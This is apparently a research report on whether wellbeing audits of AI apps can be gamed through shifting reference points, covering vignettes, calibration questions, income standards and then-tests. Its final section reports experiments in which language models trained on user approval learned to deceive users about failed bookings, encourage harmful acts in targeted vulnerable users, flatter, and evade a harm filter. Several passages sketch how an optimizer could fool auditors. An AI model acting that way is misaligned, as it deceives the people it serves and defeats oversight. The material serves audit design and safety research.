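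*Vignette Equivalence and Response Consistency* (2011), a study of job satisfaction, comes closest to a wellbeing audit. It uses British, Greek and Dutch data in which people rated their own job and a random selection from 95 invented jobs on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings of the invented jobs depended on the respondent's actual job and other personal characteristics, and the results for response consistency were similarly poor.

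People seem to judge vignettes against their own situation, which makes changes in their ratings hard for an auditor to interpret. If an app helps a woman find a much better job, the jobs in the vignettes may look worse to her afterwards, and the correction will exaggerate her gain. The correction could also understate her gain, if her new job makes her rate other people's jobs more generously. In both cases her vignette ratings change because her life has changed, so the auditor can't treat every change in them as a sign of manipulation.

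Health vignettes from World Health Organization surveys in ten countries did better on response consistency, but people from different countries and social classes appeared to see the same description as quite different levels of health. For example, *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) suggests that people in a poor country may think an obese character healthy because he evidently has enough to eat, while people in a rich country may think of diabetes.

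She also describes an accidental version of the harsh ratings in the worked example. In data from Wisconsin, older adults rated health vignettes more harshly than younger adults did, perhaps because they ignored the instruction to picture the characters as people their own age. After the correction, health didn't appear to deteriorate with age. Grol-Prokopczyk counts this as a failure of response consistency, since older people seem to hold the younger characters they imagine to a higher standard than themselves. But researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether someone sees a character's life as worse or judges it more strictly, so they have to assume that one of these isn't happening before they can estimate the other.

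In an experiment with 1,765 Americans, Grol-Prokopczyk made the characters' ages more prominent, either by introducing them as "people your age" or by stating an age close to the respondent's own. Both wordings appeared to improve consistency compared with the less prominent instructions in earlier surveys. She had no objective health measures, so she judged consistency by whether the implausible pattern among older respondents went away.

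Her study also shows a conflict between the two assumptions. The more a character resembles the respondent, the more likely the respondent is to apply the same standard to both. But if every respondent reads about a different character, the vignettes may no longer describe the same level of health to everyone. An auditor who tailored Ana's age, job and family to each user would face the same conflict.

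Anchoring vignettes may work better as pictures than as text. According to *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022), people distinguished the levels of health more easily in pictures and seemed more consistent, and the survey took much less time. Differences in how groups interpret the vignettes remained a problem with pictures.

Overall, vignette equivalence has fared worse in tests than response consistency. This is a problem for audits because a feed that changes how other people's lives look to its users undermines vignette equivalence in particular. But most of the evidence is about health, and a failure too small to matter in practice can still be statistically significant in a large survey. More generally, Wand (2013) points out in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data* that vignettes replace the assumption that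 everyone uses a scale in the same way with a new set of assumptions.

### Vignettes in the wrong order

The position formula works only if people agree on which vignette describes the worst situation and which the best, and often they don't. *anchors*, Wand, King and Lau's guide to their software for analyzing vignettes, works through a survey in which 3,500 people rated the political freedom of six characters. Only 773 of them, or 22%, used at least two different ratings and never contradicted the order the researchers intended. Another 233 gave all six characters the same rating.

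Some of the disagreement was reasonable. The researchers meant Kay, who often publishes criticism of the government in newspapers, to be the freest. Michael knows the government frowns on criticism, but he tells everyone what he thinks and doesn't believe the government would punish him for it. More respondents rated Michael freer than Kay (32%) than the reverse (24%). After Wand and colleagues reordered the vignettes to match how respondents saw them, the number of respondents who never contradicted the order rose to 1,246.

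An auditor may learn nothing from someone who puts the vignettes in the wrong order. Suppose a man rates the worse of two lives 6, the better one 3 and his own 4. His own rating is below the worse life's and above the better one's, so he could belong in any of the five positions. Researchers can drop such people, spread them evenly over the possible positions or use a statistical model to place them. Wand and colleagues compare four approaches on the same data from East Asia and Oceania, and the resulting graphs look quite different.

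An auditor should therefore choose the approach before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could argue afterwards for whichever approach favors the app. The share of users who misorder the vignettes is also worth tracking, because an app that merely confuses people about the vignettes could hide a failure without creating false gains.

### Which question comes first

King and colleagues originally asked people to rate themselves before rating the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* still recommended this order in 2009, warning that reading the vignettes first would influence the self-rating.

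A year later, Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, recommended the opposite, based on randomized experiments in a national telephone survey and an online survey. They found that people who rated the vignettes first then defined the scale more similarly. The vignettes did influence the self-ratings, but Hopkins and King saw this as a good way of explaining what the question meant. They also tried merging the two steps by having people compare themselves directly with the characters, but this made the answers less consistent and less informative.

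Later results are mixed. Paccagnella and Guidolin (2023), in *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data*, cite a small experiment with German students that did not confirm the benefit of putting vignettes first. Their own data come from an Italian online banking survey that asked how satisfied people were with the ease of using their bank's website. Putting the vignettes first affected both people's satisfaction and their use of the scale, in opposite directions.

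Opposite effects can cancel out, which makes them easy to miss. Suppose reading the vignettes first makes people half a point more satisfied but also half a point stricter with the scale. Their average rating would then be the same in either order, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the order didn't matter. Correcting for scale use would reveal the extra half point of satisfaction, which would look like a benefit of whichever app had the vignettes first in its survey.

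The survey ran in May and September 2015, so some people in the second round had already seen the vignettes. Paccagnella and Guidolin found differences between them and the newcomers. An earlier analysis by Paccagnella, using only people who took part both times, had found that the order of the self-ratings and vignettes mattered in May but no longer in September. This is probably because people remembered the vignettes from May, even if they rated themselves first in September. Repeated interviews can affect answers in other ways, but here people also carry over the standard of comparison. An auditor who uses the same vignettes every year would have trouble telling whether anyone had rated themselves before seeing them.

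The order effects also show that an anchor is easy to move. In the experiments by Hopkins and King, a few short descriptions changed how people used the scale for the next question. The researchers chose those descriptions to make answers more comparable. A coaching app could also tell its users a story about someone who lost everything and then ask how satisfied they are. If the auditor's survey arrives shortly afterwards, the app's story may act as the anchor instead of Ana's. Putting the auditor's vignettes first might weaken the app's influence, though none of these experiments tested competing stories.

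### Rating circles instead of lives

Some economists have tried to avoid stories about people. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) repeat a criticism by Angus Deaton and others that readers of vignettes differ in how much they sympathize with the character, and that they fill in missing details in ways that may depend on their own lives. A woman who has just lost her job may imagine that Ana's "steady work" is about to end.

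A calibration question is any question whose true answer is the same for everyone. Vignettes are one kind, but Benjamin and colleagues also used visual ones, such as how dark a circle is. People answered with the same slider they used for questions about their own lives, which ran from 0, the lowest level possible, to 100, the highest. Since everyone looks at the same circle, someone who rates it 80 when most people rate it 70 probably uses the scale differently, and may do the same when rating their own life.

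In their data, people's answers to calibration questions differed in a simple way. Apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a linear function of everyone else's, so two numbers describe how a person uses the scale:

answer = shifter + stretcher × (what the average respondent would answer)

The shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together. For example, a woman with a shifter of 10 and a stretcher of 0.8 gives 26 where the average respondent would give 20, and 74 where the average respondent would give 80. If she rates her life satisfaction at 74, the corrected figure is (74 − 10) / 0.8 = 80.

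Benjamin and colleagues tested calibration questions on 3,358 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, after excluding low-quality respondents. Each person answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their own wellbeing. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, and those who used more of the scale for one kind of question tended to do so for the other. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common across questions on different subjects, and the rest was specific to the subject.

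To check the correction, the researchers had people report their height both in ordinary units and on the 0–100 scale. The two answers matched more closely after the correction, as did those for weight and several other quantities.

The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with people's characteristics, but it did change several results for anxiety. This is because people differed less in how they used the scale around the average answer for life satisfaction. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to calibration questions where the average answer was near 70, but they often differed where it was around 55. An auditor might therefore need a different correction after an app has raised its users' average from 55 to 70.

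With few calibration questions, the correction is also too noisy and biased for judging individuals, so Benjamin and colleagues developed methods for correcting averages and other statistics of a whole group. An auditor could use these methods to learn how an app's users are doing on average, but not to find the particular users it has harmed.

### Why circles miss a shift in life satisfaction

A news feed has little influence on how dark a circle looks, so answers to visual questions are much harder to manipulate than ratings of a vignette about Ana. For the same reason, visual questions can miss a feed's effect on the standards people use to judge their lives, which is the kind of gaming an auditor should worry about most.

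Suppose an app teaches its users to add 10 points to every rating they give. They rate the circles 10 points higher than a control group does, so the auditor subtracts 10 points from their life satisfaction. If the app instead teaches them to add 10 points only when someone asks about their lives, they rate the circles as before. The auditor then subtracts nothing, and all 10 points look like real improvement.

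Selection would favor a version of the app that inflates only life satisfaction answers, because the correction cancels inflation that affects every answer but would leave this version's gain intact. We can't use the three-fifths figure to estimate how much of such inflation the circles would remove, because it describes people who differ in scale use for ordinary reasons.

Benjamin and colleagues see an inherent trade-off. Fully correcting for the way people answer questions about life satisfaction requires vignettes about life satisfaction, which are the calibration questions most open to bias. Adding questions on other subjects, or dropping the suspect ones, reduces the bias but makes the correction less complete.

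Visual questions could also be manipulated. Benjamin and colleagues mention research showing that how people rate the size of a box, for example, depends on which other boxes they have seen. An app that showed its users many nearly black circles could make the auditor's circles look pale. Users would then rate those circles as less dark, and the correction would raise users' life satisfaction scores. The auditor could easily spot this, though, because a wellbeing app has no good reason to show people black circles.

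The timing of the calibration questions matters too. When people answered again after a typical gap of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation between them in the stretcher had persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter. An auditor who measured scale use once, before people started using an app, would soon be working with outdated corrections. Asking again later would help, but the auditor would also need a control group to see how much scale use changes without the app. (A change in scale use without a change in feeling is scale norming, and a lower standard for one's own life is something else, though both can raise the same rating.)

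### What reviewers made of the method

Two economists evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, and both were enthusiastic. Alberto Prati's main reservation was that the evidence relies on many calibration questions. A large survey may have room for only two or three, and it isn't clear how well the correction works with so few. He suspects that the cost of extra questions is an important reason anchoring vignettes haven't become widely used in 20 years. Caspar Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples, and direct comparisons with older correction methods.

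Benjamin and colleagues replied that they would take the suggestions into account in a revised version, which they were still preparing when the reviews came out in November 2025. They plan to include data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample. These data would show whether the results hold for Americans in general, but not whether they hold for people whom an app has been trying to influence.

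In his comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) lists four assumptions behind the correction. It assumes that scale use differs between people in the linear way described above, that everyone perceives the calibration questions alike, that each person uses the scale in the same way for every question, and that people's errors are independent. An app that inflates only life satisfaction ratings violates the third assumption.

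Kaiser suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results are stable, people probably perceive the questions alike. An auditor could easily do the same, and a gain that disappeared whenever the questions about Ana were left out would be suspicious. But a stable result would not be fully reassuring, because inflation that affects only life satisfaction ratings would remain whichever circles were used.

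He also asks what the correction would do when people are responding to an intervention, as an app's users would be. Researchers could find out by deliberately moving the anchors. For example, they could randomly assign people to a month of stories about hardship, a month of advice to be content with what they have, or neither, and then ask them to rate themselves, the vignettes and the circles. If the stories lowered the vignette ratings but left the self-ratings and circle ratings unchanged, the researchers could estimate how much false improvement a feed can create this way.

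## Survey evidence on reference points that move

Researchers use vignettes and calibration questions to learn how a person uses a rating scale. An auditor can also ask people what standard they have in mind, and people can state their standard for income as an amount of money. Economists have collected such amounts since the 1970s and found that people's standards rise with their own and their neighbors' incomes. An auditor therefore has to know how far a standard would have moved without the AI before blaming the AI for the change.

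### Putting a price on a good income

The income evaluation question turns the usual satisfaction question around. Instead of rating their income, people see a list of ratings and write down an income for each. Its inventor, Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, analyzes a German version with six ratings, from "a very low income" to "a very good income". The average of the six amounts, taken in logarithms, gives the person's standard. Among 3,962 West German workers in 1997, it depended on household income y and household size n roughly as follows:

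ln(standard) = 3.611 + 0.527 × ln(y) + 0.121 × ln(n)

Van Praag uses the term "preference drift" for the effect of people's own income on their standard for a good income. If it were 0, rich and poor would have the same standard. If it were 1, standards would rise as fast as incomes, and a raise would bring no lasting satisfaction. He generally finds values of 0.5 to 0.6, so higher standards cancel a little over half of the effect of a raise.

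To turn a standard into a rating between 0 and 1, he uses

rating = N((ln(y) − ln(standard)) / 0.453)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies both formulas to a woman who lives alone and earns 4,000 marks a month.

| Situation | Income | Standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4,000 | 2,928 | 0.75 |
| Just after a 20% raise | 4,800 | 2,928 | 0.86 |
| After her standard has adjusted | 4,800 | 3,223 | 0.81 |
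| No raise, but a standard 8% lower | 4,000 | 2,686 | 0.81 |

In the long run, a chatbot that lowered her standard by 8% would raise her rating as much as an employer who paid her 20% more.

An auditor who repeats the income evaluation question would see the standard fall in the last case. A standard that fails to rise is easier to miss. Suppose the woman gets her raise and an app persuades her to keep judging her income by the old standard of 2,928 marks. Her rating stays at 0.86 and her standard hasn't fallen, so the auditor would notice the app's influence only by comparing her with people who got similar raises and didn't use the app.

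The German estimate compares people with different incomes in the same year rather than following anyone through a raise. People who want a lot of money may work harder to earn it, which would make the drift look larger than it is. The amount people call very good rises more steeply with their own income (0.571) than the amount they call very low (0.468). An auditor who wants a relatively stable standard might therefore prefer the lower amounts, though even those rise considerably with income.

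### Swiss incomes and Swiss neighbors

Lowering people's standards helps a wellbeing optimizer only if it affects the survey answers the optimizer is rewarded for. Stutzer (2003) tested for this effect in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, using Swiss interviews from 1992 to 1994. The 4,462 people in his data rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and named the monthly household income they would consider sufficient.

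Among otherwise similar people with the same income, those who named a standard twice as high were 0.27 points less satisfied. Doubling a household's income was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in satisfaction when the standard was held fixed, but only 0.19 points when it was not. Because the effects of income and the standard were almost equal and opposite, Stutzer could not reject the hypothesis that income matters only relative to the standard.

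These effects are small. By his estimate, the 8% cut that greatly raised the German woman's rating of her income would raise her life satisfaction by only about 0.03 points. A developer scored on life satisfaction therefore gains much less from lowering income standards than one scored on satisfaction with income. But with enough users, a difference of even 0.03 points could lead the developer to keep one version of an app over another.

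It's also unclear whether the answers measure aspirations. On average, people called 4,422 francs sufficient, while their households received 5,653. Stutzer replies that the answers only have to rise and fall with true aspirations. This is reasonable for a survey that nobody is trying to influence, but an app could lower what people hope for without changing the income they call sufficient.

The direction of causation is uncertain too. Unhappy people may name larger sums because they expect money to help, and neurotic people may be both less satisfied and harder to please. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the effect of the standard weakened but didn't disappear. He also tried to isolate the part of people's standards that came from the incomes around them, but the estimates were imprecise unless he assumed that only the gap between income and standard matters.

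The findings about neighbors bear more directly on news feeds. Where average income in the community was 10% higher, people's standards were 1.9% higher. Higher local prices could explain this, so Stutzer separated people who had contact with their neighbors from those who didn't. Standards were 2.3% higher for people with contact and 1.2% higher for those without, though both groups faced the same prices. Part of the effect therefore apparently depends on seeing or hearing about neighbors' lives, and a feed could change how much of that people do. However, sociable people may differ from others in ways Stutzer couldn't measure.

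Standards also seemed to rise more easily than they fell. People who used to be better off had adjusted less to their present situation than people who used to be worse off. If persuasion works the same way, it will be easier for a system to keep standards from rising than to lower them, and an auditor is more likely to miss a rise that was prevented.

### Needs and happiness in China

In *Income, Aspirations and the Hedonic Treadmill in a Poor Society*, Knight and Gunatilaka (2009) applied a similar method to about 9,500 households in rural China, asking for the minimum income the household needed for a year. The answers rose with the household's income and with the incomes of the people it compared itself with, not only with things like family size, so Knight and Gunatilaka treat them as aspirations rather than measures of physical need.

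In their simplest model, happiness H depends on income Y and aspiration A, and the aspiration depends on income:

H = aY − bA and A = cY, so H = (a − bc)Y

If bc equals a, the household is on a full "hedonic treadmill" and extra income adds nothing to its happiness. The survey pointed to a partial treadmill. If a and b are both 1 and c is 0.5, for example, half of every gain is lost. An app that reduced c to 0.3 would then make a household happier at any income without raising its income.

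How often poor people appear content depends on what interviewers ask. Among the poorest third of households, only 14% were unhappy with their lives, but 48% were dissatisfied with their incomes. An auditor who also asks about income will therefore find some hardship that poor people who say they are happy don't report when asked about life in general.

In the same 2002 survey, people who had moved from the countryside to a city reported less happiness on average than rural households. Knight and Gunatilaka (2010) looked for the reason in *Great Expectations?*, using data on 1,930 of these migrants. They attributed the unhappiness to some conditions of migrant life and to aspirations that were high compared with what the migrants had achieved.

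The comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show how happy the migrants would have been if they had stayed at home. But an AI adviser whose reward depended on users' later happiness might learn from such data to recommend staying. That would be good advice for someone with false expectations of city life, but it would be aspiration suppression for someone who would have been glad they moved, even if they wanted more afterwards.

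### Both ends of the ladder

The best-life ladder, which researchers usually call Cantril's ladder, also has the worst possible life at the bottom. If people answered by arithmetic, they would choose

step = 10 × (life − worst) / (best − worst)

If a woman's life is worth 50, and the worst and best lives she can imagine are worth 0 and 100, she stands on step 5 of a ladder from 0 to 10. If she can no longer imagine anything better than 80, she moves up to 6.25. If her best imaginable life stays at 100 but stories of war and ruin lower the worst to −50, she moves up to 6.7. An auditor who checks only whether people's hopes have shrunk would miss the second change.

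A good countermeasure would be to ask people to describe both ends of the ladder in words before they choose a step. If the woman described the top as owning a shop last year and as being free of debt this year, the auditor would know to look more closely at a higher step.

Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, explains that respondents are free to choose their own standard because nobody tells them whether to compare their life with every human life, including that of the basketball star LeBron James, or only with lives that are realistic for them. He cites an experiment in which people pictured "perfect health" as between the health of a 20-year-old and that of someone their own age. Their standard would therefore change as they grew older, even if the question stayed the same.

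The order of questions can matter as well. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found that people evaluate their lives less favorably when an interviewer has just asked them about politics. Being asked about politics doesn't make their lives worse, so it must have changed what they were thinking about or how they judged their lives. A news feed might raise these ratings by holding back political stories on days when users fill in a survey. The auditor can put the wellbeing question first and choose the day at random, but can't control what people read that morning.

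### A random number that lasts a week

An earlier question can still affect people's answers at the end of an interview. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, ran eight experiments in Israel with about 3,300 people. In one, they asked people whether the likelihood of a recession in the next few months was higher or lower than a number, randomly set at 10% or 80%, and then asked for their own estimate. Those who saw 80% gave estimates 16 percentage points higher on average.

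In another experiment, some people considered whether the average household gave more or less than 120 shekels a year to charity, and others whether it gave more or less than 12,000. In the second round, the higher number made people's estimates almost seven times as large. It also affected how much they said they would donate if they won a prize of 100,000 shekels. The researchers estimated from that round that people who believed others gave ten times as much would donate about 1.6 times as much themselves.

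The researchers asked the same people again about nine days later, without repeating the numbers. The difference in recession estimates had shrunk to 5 points, but the donation estimates still differed by a factor of about two.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues conclude that the numbers changed what people believed. The effect lasted more than a week, too long to be explained by an anchor that only briefly changes how people use the response scale. An auditor therefore wouldn't remove the effect by correcting for scale use.

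Participants in these experiments did not rate their own lives or say what income would be enough. But beliefs about what the average household gives are similar to beliefs about what it earns, and people judge themselves against others. An app could ask, "Do most families in your town live on more or less than 1,500 a month?" The question contains nothing false, but it may lower the user's estimate of what other families have. The app would have to choose the number well, because an implausibly low number has no more effect than a moderately low one. In a later experiment with 51 anchors, all those between 0 and 40% led to about the same average recession estimate.

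### Rating the past again

Fabian describes a survey of Tongans who had applied to move to New Zealand. New Zealand chooses among applicants by lottery, so the winners and losers should have been similar beforehand. Two to five years later, the winners had higher incomes, but they placed themselves no higher than the losers on a ladder from poorest to richest. When asked which step they had been on in Tonga, however, the winners placed their old lives 0.75 steps lower on average. They seem to have thought they were better off, even though they gave the same answer about their current step as people who had stayed.

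A question about the past like this one is called a then-test. Medical researchers use it to study response shift, a change in how patients judge their quality of life after an illness or treatment. Patients rate their quality of life before treatment. Afterwards, they rate it again and also re-rate how it was before. If they apply their current standard to both times, the current rating minus the re-rating measures the improvement.

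The table shows how the test would work for an app. The then-rating is the rating the user now gives to their life as it was a year ago.

| Case | Rating a year ago | Rating now | Then-rating | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better life, same standard | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A better life, higher standard | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Same life, lower standard | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Same life, lower standard, darker memory | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

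The test works well in the first three cases. It detects the improvement that a higher standard hides, and it doesn't count aspiration suppression as an improvement, because a user with a lower standard should also think better of the past. But if the app makes that user remember last year as worse than it was, all four numbers are the same as for a real improvement.

People's memories can change in this way even without an AI. Fabian recounts an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross in which students took a study skills course that had no effect on their skills. Afterwards, students who rated their skills 6 out of 10 would remember having started at 4, although they had rated themselves 6 at the time. They assumed the course must have helped and inferred their starting level from that.

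A coaching app can encourage the same mistake in many ways. It can congratulate users on how far they have come, or send them only the saddest entries from last year's diary, all of which may be accurate. Companies already show people selections of their old photographs, and a developer who kept the selections that led to the best then-test results would soon have a way to game the test.

Medical researchers compare then-ratings, which are people's later ratings of how they were doing earlier, with those of a control group. This accounts for ordinary forgetting but not for memories that an app has changed. The auditor could also save what users said about their lives before they started, and later ask them to recall facts such as their rent or how often they saw friends. If users remember these facts as worse than they first reported, and people who don't use the app don't, the auditor should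 distrust the users' then-ratings. This check can still miss distorted memories, because a user could recall every fact correctly but misremember how they felt.

### Feeling, standard and scale

A rating can rise because the person feels better, because their standard has fallen, or because the numbers now mean something else to them. Fabian calls the last of these scale norming. For example, someone who already answers 8 and expects life to keep improving may want to leave room for higher ratings later, and so keep answering 8 each year while becoming steadily more satisfied.

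Feelings can also change while a person's standard stays the same. A man with a burn scar may stop minding it after a year or two, although the scar is still there and he judges his life by the same standard. Fabian calls this adaptation. A gratitude exercise changes the standard instead. People who concentrate on what they have start to judge their lives more generously, and they really do feel better as a result. Successful aspiration suppression has the same effects, so evidence that users feel better doesn't rule out that the app is suppressing their aspirations.

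Ordinary rating questions can't separate these changes. The table shows how an auditor might do it with three additional questions if people answer honestly.

| Why the rating rose | Income called sufficient | "Are you more satisfied than last month?" | Darkness of a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better feeling, same standard | Same | Yes | Same |
| Lower standard, better feeling | Lower | Yes | Same |
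| Higher numbers for the same feeling | Same | No | Higher |

The question about last month doesn't use numbers, so a change in how people use the scale shouldn't affect it. It would expose an app that had taught people to inflate only their life satisfaction ratings, which questions about circles would not detect. Fabian recommends asking the question monthly so that people have little time to forget. But it also asks about the past, so users who believe in the app may answer as Ross's students did. Coached users can also learn to say yes.

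Such comparisons often disagree with ratings even when nobody is interfering. In two years of a British panel, people's answers about whether they had become more or less satisfied correlated at only 0.22 with their life satisfaction ratings. In a German panel, people's recollections of how satisfied they had been a year earlier correlated at 0.5 with what they had reported at the time. Fabian argues that researchers are too quick to blame memory for these disagreements and that scale norming could be part of the reason.

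To test his argument, Fabian had 278 students and 1,050 other Australians draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their current satisfaction and gave the rating they would have given ten years ago. For about 6%, the line showed a large change but the two ratings hardly differed. Another 7% gave ratings that moved in the opposite direction from their line. He reasons that a poor memory should distort the line and the earlier rating equally, so it can't explain the disagreement.

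Careless answers might explain some of it, as he admits, and so might scale points that are very far apart in people's minds. All the answers came from a single survey, so nobody observed a person's scale changing over the years. The results make scale norming plausible, but they don't provide a rate that an auditor could subtract. Studies of response shift in medicine don't provide one either. A meta-analysis of 19 of them found mostly small effects, in different directions.

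The money question is also limited to income. Van Praag doubts that anyone could easily adapt his method to health or housing, and adapting it to friendship would be harder still. For anything other than income, auditors would have to rely more on what people say in their own words. Fabian suggests asking respondents to describe what each point on the scale means to them, and asking again in later surveys.

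An example from research on cancer patients shows how much a rating alone can leave out. An interviewer asked a man in the early stages of chemotherapy whether his condition limited his hobbies. He said that his hobby was gardening, that it had become very difficult, and that he was limited "quite a bit". Four weeks later, he could no longer garden at all and had taken up reading, and he answered "a little".

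## Experiments and field studies with AI systems

An AI system can game an audit by any of the three routes only if it finds behavior that raises a score without helping people, and people respond to that behavior. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, the first by training language models on the approval of simulated users and the second by measuring how real people react to advice, flattery and help from ordinary chatbots. None of the experiments described here trained a system against an aspiration index or anchoring vignettes, so applying their results to such audits is an inference.

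### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round they collected conversations and trained the model toward the replies in the best-rated ones and away from the replies in the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

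There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, they asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. In the third, they asked whether they should try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

Before this training, the model mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging some users to take drugs or steal, and telling others that it had booked their trip when the booking had failed. Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed similar behavior.

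The booking conversations come closest to aspiration suppression. After a failed booking, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to mind the error. The model couldn't fix the booking, so weakening the user's wish to travel was one of the few ways left to avoid a bad rating. However, the user was simulated by software, and a trip is a much smaller aspiration than a career.

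In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of such users. The model learned to recognize them from details of their background and to encourage only them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when those details didn't describe them as gullible.

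Targeting of a small share of users would be hard to detect in a wellbeing audit. Suppose an app talks 2% of its users out of their ambitions, and each of them becomes 2 points more satisfied. Average satisfaction rises by only 0.04 points, and the average aspiration hardly changes. An auditor who interviews 100 users at random has a 13% chance of missing everyone affected. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, but an outside auditor can do this only if the developer shares those replies.

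### Filters and subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. This reduced the harmful behavior only a little but improved the models' results on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem even without the safety examples. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users rewarded harm, there was no difference in scores.

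The second remedy was to filter the conversations with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed those it rated harmful before the next round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model being trained from learning to give false confirmations. That model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

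This is fairly direct evidence of a second-order Goodhart effect in a language model. The researchers added a check, and further training favored behavior that passed it. The evidence is limited because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate, and they admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough. They also cite a concurrent study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can lead a model to convince raters of wrong answers.

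A developer could replace thumbs-up ratings with a satisfaction score and an aspiration index. The same training procedure would then probably find replies that raise both, and one obvious way to do so is to have users rehearse ambitious answers. Training can only reinforce replies that the model already produces occasionally, but a coaching chatbot's replies often include questions about goals.

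The inference is less certain because the simulated users rated the model within one or two turns, whereas an auditor might call after six months. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than before. A developer who keeps the best of several finished versions would avoid this training problem, because that method doesn't depend on learning which reply caused the later answer.

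Researchers could test the inference with simulated users. They could give each user a private aspiration and a separate rule for answering surveys, train a chatbot on satisfaction and stated aspirations, and track whether the private aspirations change. This would show whether training leads the chatbot to coach users on their survey answers, but not whether real people would follow the coaching.

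Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. Either way, an auditor who searched a wellbeing optimizer's reasoning for bad intentions might find only concern for people's wellbeing.

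### Advice that people say they follow

Real people seem to act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The advice chatbot came in eight versions, which differed in their safety instructions, how practical the advice was meant to be, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the user.

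Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people with a personal problem said that they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot gave tips about hobbies too. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. (They don't accept everything, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.)

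Following advice did not lead to higher wellbeing. The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the second interview, the difference was no longer detectable.

The temporary drop would matter if a developer selected chatbots by how people feel when a conversation ends. That developer would have chosen the hobby chatbot, although it did nothing about anyone's career. Under repeated selection, a coaching app might learn to change the subject whenever a user brings up a difficult ambition. This did not happen in the experiment, because nobody was training GPT-4o on the wellbeing scores. It is mildly reassuring that one conversation about a personal problem with an ordinary chatbot made no lasting difference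 to reported wellbeing.

Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed advice. Those who said they had also reported larger gains in wellbeing, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. One explanation is that motivated people both act on advice and feel better over time. Another, which the researchers mention, is that some people report both because they think the study expects it. An auditor who asks users whether they have acted on their plans would face the same uncertainty, and a developer could make it worse by having the app ask them first.

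### Flattery and people's judgment of themselves

Chatbots can also change the standard by which people judge their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users excessively. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

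Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that sided with either them or the readers. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's average ratings compared with the other replies.

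| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, which are the best guide to ordinary use. Neither the warmth of the reply nor whether it was labeled as coming from a machine made a significant difference, so such a label is unlikely to protect users.

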